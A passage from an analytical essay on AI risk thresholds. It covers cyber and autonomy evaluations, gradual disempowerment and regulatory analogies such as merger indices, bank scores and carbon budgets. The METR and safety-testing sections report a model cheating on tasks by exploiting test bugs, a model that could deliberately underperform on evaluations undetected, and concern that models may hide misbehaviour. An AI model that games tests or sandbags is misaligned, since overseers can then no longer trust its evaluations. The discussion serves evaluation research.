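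OpenAI had to decide whether Astra met its "Critical" threshold before AISI published these results. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

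The designation followed on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the problems in training. It built a new benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and developed working exploits for them.

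This is much stronger evidence than a quiz score, because the targets were real software. The company still had to judge that success against a few systems implied the ability to attack "many" critical ones. No score was sufficient by itself. The perfect score was among the least informative, since it could have come from memory and couldn't show how far Astra's ability exceeded the benchmark. The later AISI result supports the designation, though it comes from a simulation.

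Another developer might have judged the same evidence differently. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) point out that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to start a programme costing more than $100 million to secure critical software, while GPT-5.5 had a much less dramatic launch despite performing about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Evaluators may therefore classify the same model differently even when the scores agree, which is the reliability problem Kasirzadeh describes.

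### Autonomy and self-improvement

METR measures autonomy mainly through time horizons. It gives models software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This puts very different models on one scale, but it requires a clear rule for what counts as success.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and could not settle on such a rule. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. The time horizon depended on what METR did with those attempts:

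- If they count as failures, which is METR's standard method, it is about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours).
- If METR discards them, it is 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours).
- If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours.

The highest estimate is over 20 times the lowest, and the top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. Counting those attempts as failures or successes is not obviously right either, because a model that cheats has not shown whether it could have solved the task honestly.

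METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This method is reasonable for a model that seems to be roughly on trend, but it would be poor at detecting a sudden jump, which a self-improvement threshold should catch.

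The cheating is also direct evidence of what the model tends to do, and whether people lose control of a model depends on its tendencies as well as its abilities. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, since this suggests the company would also notice something worse. But METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. Tendencies are hard to test if a clean result can mean either that the model is safe or that it is good at hiding its behaviour.

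Time horizons may also overstate what models can do outside tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that software can mark as right or wrong. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which models manage far shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. This data is also biased, because employees choose which tasks to give a model, but it comes from the kind of work the self-improvement threshold concerns.

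METR has tried to close this gap with its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title is a warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Tasks like this are closer to real research, but scoring them takes human judgement, so they lose some of the objectivity that made time horizons attractive.

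The alternative is to observe AI research itself. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn and estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But outsiders cannot fully check the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

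### Using a test to rule danger out

One defence of all these tests is that they do not need to estimate a risk if they can rule it out. If a catastrophe requires some ability and the model clearly lacks it, the company does not have to work out how that ability might lead to harm, which is uncertain. A fairly crude test is enough, as long as dangerous models reliably pass it. Safe models may pass it too, in which case the company would add some unnecessary safeguards.

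METR used a test this way for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Even the top of this wide range was under six hours, and METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. An error large enough to make the estimate useless for forecasting can be harmless when the model is far below the danger level.

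This use of a test depends on the model doing its best. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes adversarial tests in which GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI had pushed the model to do this, so the result does not show that Astra hides its abilities of its own accord. Even so, a low score is now weaker evidence of safety.

Mowshowitz raises this doubt about biology in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, his commentary on OpenAI's system card from November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising tests, and it scored slightly lower on the tests for OpenAI's "High" level in biology. A drop this small may well be noise, and OpenAI rated the model "High" anyway. But a developer that relied on low scores to rule out danger would have to investigate whether such a drop was real.

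A test of this kind is of little further use once models pass it. Passing removes the argument that a model is safe but doesn't prove that it is dangerous, which is how Anthropic ended up in its zone of ambiguity. A company can then apply safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did for biology and OpenAI did for Astra in August. This is defensible, but a "cannot rule out" verdict will also apply to nearly every later model, and companies can't use it to decide how much stronger the safeguards should be.

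Testers can also build harder tests, but these stay useful for less and less time. The Jakarta Post reported that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks is also becoming too easy. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process. AISI keeps the limit because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but the results understate what the newest ones can do.

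Laboratory trials remain useful as evidence for longer, but their results arrive late. Hong and colleagues started theirs in June 2025 and published the results in February 2026, when the models they had tested were already out of date.

The history of the frameworks fits this limited use of tests quite well. In 2023, Anthropic could test a model similar to Claude 2, find it below the level of concern for biology, and reasonably treat the question as settled for the time being, without needing a test that predicted epidemics. Measurability in this limited sense could therefore have influenced which risks developers listed. It is a weaker explanation for why those risks are still listed. Anthropic kept biological weapons in its policy after its quick tests could no longer rule out danger, as one would expect if it had listed them mainly because of their severity.

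### Which risks are measurable, and in what sense

The listed risks are mostly measurable, in that testers can assess the relevant ability before release and people could observe the harm. How ability translates into harm is much less certain.

| Risk | Can testers measure the ability before release? | Is the link from ability to harm known? | Can people observe the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes, but quick tests no longer rule danger out for leading models | No; there is only a rough uplift estimate for 2025 models | Yes, though tracing an outbreak to a model could be hard |
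| Chemical weapons | Partly; OpenAI relies mainly on biological tests | No | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Yes, including simulations of whole attacks | Partly; the effect of active defenders is unclear | Yes |
| AI self-improvement | Partly; results depend on scoring rules and favour tidy tasks | No | Partly, as faster progress, and only after the fact |
| Loss of control | Partly for abilities, much less for tendencies | No | Yes for open misbehaviour, no for misbehaviour that a model conceals |
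| Harmful manipulation | Yes, in conversations | No | Partly; an influence operation may be visible when its effect on votes is not |

Cyberattack comes closest to being measurable in all three senses. Real cases are also starting to accumulate. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. With enough such cases, analysts could compare what models do in cyber ranges with what attackers achieve using those models. No comparable record exists for biological weapons, so the link between a model's abilities and actual harm may stay uncertain there no matter how good the tests become.

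The definition of "measurable" that best fits the lists is that developers can test a model before release and, in particular, show that it is still too weak to be dangerous. Most of the listed risks had such a test in 2023 or could expect one, but gradual disempowerment did not. The lists could not have depended on developers knowing how a score translates into a probability of catastrophe, because no listed risk met that standard in 2023 and none fully meets it now. If people only had to be able to observe the harm, gradual disempowerment would not clearly be excluded, because part of it would show up in wages and tax receipts.

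## Arguments that structural risks cannot have capability thresholds

The lack of a pre-release test for gradual disempowerment may only mean that nobody has built one yet. But there are also arguments that structural risks resist capability thresholds in principle. "In principle" can have three meanings here:

- There is nothing to measure, because a phrase like "human influence" does not pick out a definite quantity.
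- There is something to measure, but no test of a single model can reveal it.
- People can measure it, but only when it is too late to act.

If there is nothing to measure, no threshold of any kind is possible. If the only problem is that tests of single models fail, a government could still set a threshold on something else, such as how heavily an economy relies on AI. If measurements come too late, faster data or a more cautious limit might be enough.

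### Harm depends on more than the model

A capability threshold treats the model as the source of danger. One objection is that the harm, H, depends on the model's capability (c), on how people use it (u) and on the social setting (s):

H = f(c, u, s)

A company can measure c before release, but it can only guess at u and s, and it controls neither. A capability threshold therefore works only if there is some level c* at which H stays acceptable for all plausible values of u and s.

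Suppose two countries give the same model to their civil services. The harm is the share of all administrative decisions that AI makes and no human official is willing to reconsider. The simplest version of the formula multiplies the three quantities. All the numbers are invented.

| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions the model can make competently (c) | 80% | 80% |
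| Share of those that the government hands over (u) | 25% | 75% |
| Share of those that no official will reconsider (s) | 10% | 80% |
| Harm (H = c × u × s) | 2% | 48% |

If neither country should accept an H above 5%, the first could use a model that makes every decision competently, because its H would be 2.5%. The second would have to refuse any model that can competently make more than about 8% of decisions (0.05 ÷ (0.75 × 0.8)). A developer that sells to both has to choose between a threshold that rules out nearly every useful model and one that leaves the second country unprotected.

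A safe c* always exists, because a system as weak as a pocket calculator poses no structural risk, but c* may be too low to be useful. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that even AI far below superintelligence can make people lose some control over their lives just by disrupting the systems they rely on.

Real countries may well differ as much as the two in the example. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a philosopher's critique of gradual catastrophe scenarios, Jedlička (2026) expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different effects from country to country. The European Union's labour protections and social security may help it absorb job losses. The Communist Party's hold on China's economy lets it control deployment more tightly, while the United States has relied more on voluntary measures.

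One reply is that developers set capability thresholds for the listed risks, even though those also depend on usage and setting. For example, a model that helps someone grow a pathogen does less harm where doctors detect outbreaks early, and one that finds software flaws does less harm where organisations install updates quickly.

The difference is one of degree and lies mostly in u. One determined attacker may be enough for a biological catastrophe, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can reasonably assume that a few of them are malicious. It can therefore set c* with the worst user in mind without being absurdly cautious. Gradual disempowerment requires thousands of firms and agencies to delegate heavily to AI, which no single user can bring about.

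Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly contrasts CBRN risk with multi-agent and non-linear risks. Chin classifies CBRN risk as "single-agent" and "linear", with a direct path from a capable model to the harm, and suggests traditional risk management for linear risks. In multi-agent risks, nobody can trace the harm back to one agent, and researchers often call risks with non-linear paths structural. The contrast is somewhat oversimplified, since Chin also describes CBRN harm as mostly confined to those directly involved, which is hardly true of a contagious disease.

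The objection is also weaker if the strongest form of the gradual disempowerment theory is right. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms and states to use AI wherever it outperforms people, and that those who hold back lose ground. If so, high capability leads to heavy delegation almost everywhere, how and where AI is used varies little, and capability predicts harm fairly well. Jedlička criticizes the assumption that capability leads to delegation as technological determinism. Someone who thinks disempowerment is nearly inevitable therefore has less reason to reject capability thresholds than someone who thinks it depends on politics.

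Where usage and setting do vary widely, the objection shows that no test of a single model can reveal the harm, but it gives no reason to think the harm is unmeasurable. In the example, a government could work out H from its own records.

### Ten developers, none over the limit

Suppose ten developers each sell a model that raises the share of a country's important decisions delegated to AI by 3 percentage points, and that delegation becomes dangerous at 25%. Each developer has promised to add no more than 5 points. All ten keep their promise, but the total is 30%, which is above the danger point.

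A stricter limit would help only if the number of developers stayed the same. Ten developers could add 2.5 points each before the total reached 25%, but twenty could add only 1.25 each. The right limit for each developer depends on how many others there are, which it cannot learn by testing its own model.

Anthropic's 2023 policy counted only devastation that would not have happened without the model. If any one of the ten developers had stayed out of the market, the total would have been 27%, still past the danger point. By Anthropic's test, no single developer caused the harm that all ten caused together. In a real market, losing one developer might make even less difference, because its customers would probably switch to another.

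Derek Parfit described the moral version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. The victims end up in agony, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it harms nobody by itself.

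Later philosophers disagreed about whether a single act in such a case makes no difference. Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that some act must trigger the harm, so anyone who does not know which act it is must take into account a small chance of causing a large harm. In the example, the triggering act is the ninth developer's, which raises the total from 24% to 27%. A developer that did not know its place in the order would have a one in ten chance of being the ninth. Julia Nefsky replied that some collective harms may have no such trigger. This dispute matters less for AI policy than for ethics, because a government can limit a total without first deciding who is to blame for it.

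Kasirzadeh objects that Anthropic's 2023 policy overlooked combined harm, and she gives two examples. In the first, automation builds up across many fields. In the second, which is ordinary misuse, an attacker combines several models that testers have found safe. Combined harm is therefore a problem for the listed risks too, and nobody has concluded from this that cyberattacks cannot have a threshold.

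Kasirzadeh suggests that developers could build simulators to predict how several models would interact. She warns that the results might not carry over to the real world, so developers should not rely on a simulator alone. A simulator would also need information about other companies' models, which a developer may not have.

The total in the example can be measured, but a limit that each developer checks against its own model fails. The argument therefore counts against relying on ten separate company policies, not against thresholds in general. Environmental regulators, for instance, already limit the total pollution from many sources. The argument supports the claim that no test of a single model can reveal the danger more strongly than the point about usage and setting does, because it would hold even if every country used AI in the same way.

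### Small steps and hidden tipping points

Some structural harms build up in small steps. If a government delegates one more decision in a thousand to AI, its citizens have about as much influence as before. The same is true of each further step, yet at the end the citizens have no influence left. Since no single step turns a safe situation into a dangerous one, any threshold looks arbitrary. This is a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else.

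The argument does not apply to every structural risk. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's submarine example, the danger could arise as soon as a rival state learns that its submarines can be tracked. A navy could also test its tracking ability directly, although the test would not predict how the rival would react.

An arbitrary line can be useful even where the change is gradual. People become fit to vote gradually, but the law has to set an age, and eighteen is a reasonable one. Frontier AI frameworks contain such lines too. Kasirzadeh objects that developers have not rigorously justified their figures for deaths and economic damage, and that a company could argue for a higher figure to make its models count as less risky. A limit on delegation would attract similar lobbying, and probably more of it, since it would affect nearly every industry.

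The change may also be less smooth than it looks. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040, when manipulation, mass surveillance, insecure household devices and unemployment have left institutions weak and distrusted. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A more resilient society might suffer far less damage from the same attack. A developer's cyber evaluation might identify the model that made the attack possible, but it could not measure how fragile the society was.

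If there is a tipping point like this, a threshold need not be arbitrary, because the system starts to behave differently at a real level, but that level is hard to find. Kasirzadeh lists risk assessments, historical trends, expert consensus and continuous monitoring as things to consider when setting critical thresholds for social risks, but leaves the actual values to later work. She also says that researchers have yet to identify early warning signals for a system close to tipping. Kulveit and colleagues likewise list tipping points among their open research questions. Ecologists who look for such signals in lakes can compare many lakes, including some that have already tipped, but nobody has a record of societies that lost their influence to AI.

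Gradual change does not by itself support any of the three meanings of "in principle". A quantity such as temperature can change smoothly and still be easy to measure. But if there is a hidden tipping point, people might measure society's fragility quite accurately and still discover that point only after passing it.

### Missing mechanisms

To locate a tipping point, researchers need a model of how society reaches it. Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. provide too little of one. He objects that in their scenarios, feedback only makes things worse and the public hardly reacts. He also says they pay little attention to processes that changed the course of earlier technologies, such as organised resistance and conflict between winners and losers.

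Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI. These cases show that people resist, but they don't establish that resistance works, and Jedlička himself notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived.

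The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether the state, the economy and culture could keep one another in check. They argue that such checks can backfire. For example, a government might tax AI profits and pay its citizens an income, which would protect them from the market but leave them dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-assisted policing to make protest less effective. Still, they do not specify how much resistance would stop the process, or at what stage, so nobody can turn the scenario into a forecast.

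This matters for thresholds because the same reading could precede different outcomes. Suppose AI makes 20% of government decisions in two countries. In one, a backlash brings the share down to 10%, while in the other nobody objects and it rises to 40%. Publishing the figure could also change the outcome. Jedlička mentions bank runs, in which customers' belief that a bank will fail makes it fail. A warning about AI could have the opposite effect. If voters hear that their country is close to a limit, they may demand restrictions, and the country may never reach it. The warning would have worked, but it would look like a false alarm, and researchers could not easily tell whether the limit had been in the right place.

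Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody may be able to track or predict the combined effect of many small disruptions. She replies that taking this complexity into account helps researchers design more targeted monitoring, and she recommends refining the theory with simulations. This is a good reason to want such monitoring, but it does not show that the monitoring would work. Jedlička does not offer a ready tool either, and he concedes that he has not fully turned his mechanisms into a systematic procedure for building scenarios.

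*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides the path to permanent disempowerment into steps. AI systems first take over important decisions, then people lose meaningful agency, then they lose any realistic means of getting it back, and the loss becomes permanent. Each transition needs its own evidence. A capability test is relevant mainly to the first step, since it can show whether a model is able to take over a decision.

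Nobody could defend a particular threshold today because these scenarios have gaps. Further research may fill those gaps, so they do not show that a threshold is impossible in principle.

### When help becomes displacement

The claim that there is nothing to measure is best supported by disagreement about the baseline. To say that people have lost influence, one must know how much they had or ought to have, and be able to tell AI that helps them from AI that displaces them.

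Suppose an official used to decide 20 benefit claims a day and now approves 200 that an AI system has prepared. She may be much more productive, or she may be signing whatever appears on the screen. A count of her decisions would be the same in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues also list how to distinguish such cases as an open question. They add that for many social systems, researchers have no external reference point for judging how well they serve people. Today's institutions are not an ideal baseline either, since they only partly satisfy people's preferences.

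Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, control comes in degrees and depends on who is pursuing which goal. A minister who automates the benefits office may gain control over welfare spending while claimants lose control over their own cases. People can also lose control over a minor goal and keep it over a more important one, as when a family lets an AI system plan its meals but still decides where to live. Human influence can therefore be expressed as a single number only after someone specifies whose influence it is and over what.

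Sienicki and Sienicki run into the same difficulty with a broader quantity, the gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them. They write it as a subtraction:

G(t) = C<sub>AI</sub>(t) − C<sub>control</sub>(t)

They warn that neither term has an agreed scale, so the formula is only conceptual shorthand and gives no universal safety threshold. They also point out that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option to replace the AI system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. This is a problem for the delegation share in the example of the ten developers, because a share of 30% might be harmless in a country that can easily take its decisions back.

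However, people often measure things they cannot agree how to define. Governments have published poverty statistics for decades while economists argued about what poverty is. The frameworks also contain baselines that somebody had to choose. OpenAI, for example, chose 2021 as its baseline year for judging how much a model helps with biological weapons, though there was no biological reason it had to be that year. Researchers could similarly choose a year, a group of people and a set of decisions, and ask whether the group can still change those decisions as easily as it could in that year.

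This comparison is limited because hardly anyone wants a biological attack, whereas many people will want to delegate to AI. AI may make public services cheaper and faster, and some citizens never had much influence over officials anyway. Limiting delegation would therefore involve a political judgement about how much influence people may give up, which an AI company has little authority to make for them.

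The disagreement shows that there is no single neutral measure of human influence, though some aspects of it may still be measurable. If anything, it is a reason for legislatures to choose the measure and the limit.

### Institutions that would have to respond

Gradual disempowerment may have weakened legislatures by the time a limit on it matters. Statistical offices, courts, parliaments and the press would gather the evidence of lost influence and act on it, and the same process weakens all of them. As the danger grew, their evidence would become less trustworthy and their responses weaker. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the process could undermine the usual ways in which societies correct their course. For example, officials who review an AI system's decisions may need other AI systems to understand those decisions.

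Chin and colleagues divide staying in control into sensing, deciding and intervening, each of which can fail separately. Sensing fails when indicators are biased, too coarse or out of date. Decisions fail when an institution is paralysed or too rigid, and interventions fail when they come at the wrong time or in the wrong place. Better indicators would improve only sensing, so a statistical office could still report a decline accurately to a parliament that could no longer act on it.

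*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which looks ahead to around 2049, describes how an indicator could point in the wrong direction. An institution creates a formal channel for contesting AI decisions and appears to take objections seriously, which gives it the legitimacy to delegate even more to AI. The paper calls this "legitimacy laundering". An indicator that counted such channels as a sign of human influence would rise while actual influence fell. This is a conjecture about future institutions, but complaints procedures that rarely change a decision are already familiar.

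The listed risks have a similar problem. Companies test their own models, and GPT-6 Astra could underperform on evaluations undetected when OpenAI pushed it to. Outside testers such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute provide a partial check. For structural risks, an international body could assess a country without depending on its government. A parliament could also decide in advance which indicators to use and what must happen when one crosses a limit, while it still has the power to do so. But as Kulveit and colleagues point out, the more economic value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

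People can also react without any official indicator. Jedlička stresses that they respond to a technology as they interpret it, and that shared interpretations can grow into political movements. Society therefore depends less on official statistics, but public alarm is not very accurate. Jedlička notes that when a company lays off staff, the political effect depends less on whether AI caused the layoffs than on whom the public blames.

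The argument about weakened institutions is convincing for the late stages of disempowerment but much less so for the early ones, when courts and parliaments still work. It supports the claim that measurements can come too late to act on, which is also a reason to choose indicators and limits soon.

### Late detection and irreversibility

Even when institutions work well, evidence of a structural harm may arrive slowly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises this concern about armed forces, where human control could decline so subtly that nobody notices until people have given up their authority. Jedlička offers fossil fuels as a historical parallel, since their effect on the climate became clear only after societies depended on them.

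Lateness matters more if the change can't be reversed. *Policy myopia* proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which normal institutional processes can no longer restore lost human skills. Rebuilding them would take such large and sustained investment that no institution would find it rational when highly capable AI was available instead.

A warning can come too late if delegation grows quickly. Suppose delegation becomes irreversible at 25% of decisions and grows by 3 percentage points a year. Statistics take two years to appear, and a new law takes three more years to have an effect. Delegation grows by 15 points in those five years, so the government has to treat 10% as the alarm level (25 − 3 × 5). If delegation grows by 6 points a year instead, it gains 30 points in the same period, so no alarm level is low enough and the government would have to act before delegation had started.

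The 25% limit may also change. According to the same paper, the reversibility threshold depends on how fast AI capabilities grow, how much institutions have delegated to AI and where people have lost skills. Faster AI progress could therefore both raise the growth rate in the calculation and lower the limit.

Early detection is still possible in principle. The outcome depends on how quickly delegation grows compared with how quickly a society can notice and respond, and governments can speed up both noticing and responding. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* itself suggests that time-series forecasting or long-term studies might detect disempowerment before the worst effects, once researchers have a clearer concept of it.

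The loss might also be reversible. Jedlička thinks that a long period of gradual disempowerment could end in a sudden revolt or revolution, as has happened under regimes that seemed stable. But he notes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and he warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of expecting humanity to recover from every danger because it has recovered from earlier ones.

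If evidence of the harm arrives too late, people need an earlier signal, and model capability could be one. An employer has little reason to give a job to a model that cannot do it, so testing whether models can do the job could warn people before delegation becomes widespread. A low score would suggest that mass displacement is not imminent, much as Anthropic's early tests suggested that its model could give little help with biological weapons. But a low score would be less reassuring here than in biology, because many less capable systems can also collectively erode people's influence.

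A capability threshold can be useful for a structural risk even if it does not measure the harm, as long as crossing it makes people look at what is happening outside the model. Crossing the threshold could oblige companies to report how customers use their models, and governments to start tracking delegation and prepare a response. A high score would not show that displacement was going to happen, since that depends on how people use the model and on the society around it.

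## Thresholds for harms with many contributors

Governments have long dealt with harms that many firms cause together, such as less competitive markets, fragile financial systems and a warming climate. Similarly, ten AI developers who each keep within their own limit could together push a country past a safe level of delegation. Some regulators respond to such harms with an aggregate threshold, which limits the total for a whole market or society. Others impose extra duties on the largest contributors.

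### Mergers

American competition authorities measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in it. If four firms have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

If the two smallest firms merge, the shares become 40%, 30% and 30%, and the index rises to

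40² + 30² + 30² = 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400

Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index runs from near zero for a market of tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly.

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued their current Merger Guidelines in December 2023, and the FTC's new chairman kept them in force in February 2025. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. The merger in the example far exceeds both thresholds. It would also have exceeded the more lenient 2010 thresholds of 2,500 and 200. The agencies have a separate presumption for mergers that create a firm with more than 30% of the market, but it doesn't apply here because the merged firm has exactly 30%.

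Merging companies must notify the agencies of any deal above a certain value and wait before completing it. If the agencies object, they have to persuade a court, where the companies can argue that the merger is harmless despite the numbers. So although the index describes a whole market, the duty to notify and wait falls on two identifiable companies when they are seeking clearance to merge.

This works fairly well as a screen, although much depends on how the agencies define the market. When the FTC stopped Staples from buying Office Depot in 1997, the two chains together had only about 5.5% of all sales of everyday office supplies. But there were only three office superstore chains, and the judge agreed that superstores were a separate market. Economists also dispute whether the level of the index or its rise matters more. Nocke and Whinston argued in 2022 that the rise is a good guide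 to the harm from a merger, while the level has much less support in theory.

A bigger gap is that companies can grow without merging. In 2024 a federal judge found that Google had about 89% of the American market for general search, a share that alone puts the index at nearly 8,000. The merger threshold didn't help, so the government had to bring a monopoly case, which took almost four years to reach that ruling. AI use mostly spreads in a similar way, through many separate decisions to adopt it. An AI rule modelled on merger control would need an equivalent of the merger, a step that requires someone to ask permission. One such step could be a government agency's decision to hand a whole function to an AI system.

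### Banks whose failure would spread

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, designed a score for how much damage a bank's failure would do to the global financial system. The score covers five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border business. For each indicator within these categories, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and express the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percent.

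Suppose a bank has 3% of the sample's total for size, 1% for services that would be hard to replace, and 2% in each of the other three categories. Its score is

(300 + 100 + 200 + 200 + 200) ÷ 5 = 200

A bank that scores 130 or more counts as globally systemically important. Its national supervisor must make it fund itself with more of its shareholders' money. This surcharge starts at 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets and rises with the score. The bank in the example would face the 1% surcharge. The list published in November 2024 had 29 banks, and the highest surcharge was 2.5%.

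The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, concluded in 2021 that this and related reforms had made large banks more resilient. Two failures in March 2023 showed the limits of these reforms. Silicon Valley Bank, with assets of about $209 billion, was not on the list, but when it collapsed the American authorities declared a systemic risk and protected all its depositors. Credit Suisse was on the list and met its capital requirements, but customers withdrew their money anyway and the Swiss government had to arrange a rescue.

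The Basel Committee meant the score to measure how bad a bank's failure would be, not how likely it was, so the Credit Suisse case is weaker evidence against the score than it looks. Silicon Valley Bank is a bigger problem for the score. It had lost money on bonds when interest rates rose, and so had many other banks, which is why officials feared that the panic would spread. The indicators cover each bank's size and connections but largely miss the possibility that many medium-sized banks have made the same mistake. A similar score for AI developers could miss thousands of small organisations relying on models with the same flaw.

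The scores are also shares of a total, so if every bank in the sample doubled in size, no score would change, although the system might well be more dangerous. Some banks also shrink their balance sheets at the end of the year, when supervisors take most of the measurements. The Basel Committee proposed in 2024 to use averages over the year instead.

### A carbon budget that nobody could divide

Climate policy has the clearest limit on total contributions. Research published in 2009 established that peak warming depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people emit in total, and very little on when or where they emit it, so scientists can calculate a budget. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put it at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, or 400 billion for a two-in-three chance. The budget depends on how much risk people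 accept, which science cannot settle. According to the Global Carbon Project, about 170 billion tonnes remained for the even chance at the start of 2026, roughly four years of emissions at the current rate.

Governments never agreed on how to divide this budget. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and produces about 13% of its carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. Equal shares per person would give it about 7 billion tonnes, less than a year and a half of its present emissions. Shares in proportion to current emissions would give it about 22 billion, more than four years' worth. Countries that industrialised early prefer the second rule, while India would get more under the first. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target, and no institution can make the targets add up to the budget.

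A limit on the same kind of quantity has helped reduce emissions in the European Union, which has authority over the emitters. Since 2005 it has capped total emissions from power stations and heavy industry and required companies to hold a permit for each tonne. It issued too many permits at first, and their price fell to almost nothing in 2007. But by 2024 these emissions were about half their 2005 level, though cheaper renewable energy also contributed to the decline.

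Decades of good data on the total did not lead to a worldwide limit, because measuring the total did not determine who should contribute less. A limit on delegation to AI would raise the same question between countries, and between developers within one country.

### Online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act bases its threshold on the number of users, not on measured harm. The European Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The company must then assess at least once a year whether its service creates systemic risks, including risks to elections, public debate, fundamental rights, public health and the wellbeing of children. It must also reduce the risks it finds, pay for an independent audit and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine it up to 6% of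 its worldwide turnover.

This law uses the user count only to decide which companies have to investigate. The investigation itself is qualitative, so the law could work without an agreed unit of damage to democracy. The user count is a usage threshold, because a platform can cross it without any change in its technology.

One early case suggests that the duty has some force. In 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission objected that the company had not first assessed whether the app was addictive, and TikTok withdrew the rewards programme from the EU and promised not to bring it back. The wider record is weaker. Civil society groups complained that the first published risk assessments contained little data for checking the companies' conclusions. The Commission's first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading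 verification badges and failures of transparency, which are much easier to prove than damage to public debate.

Even the user count led to lawsuits. The fashion retailer Zalando argued that only some of its 83 million users saw products from outside sellers, the part of its business that the law covers. The EU's General Court rejected this in 2025 because Zalando could not separate those users from the rest. Chatbots could now meet the threshold too. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to September 2025.

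### Reach in the EU AI Act

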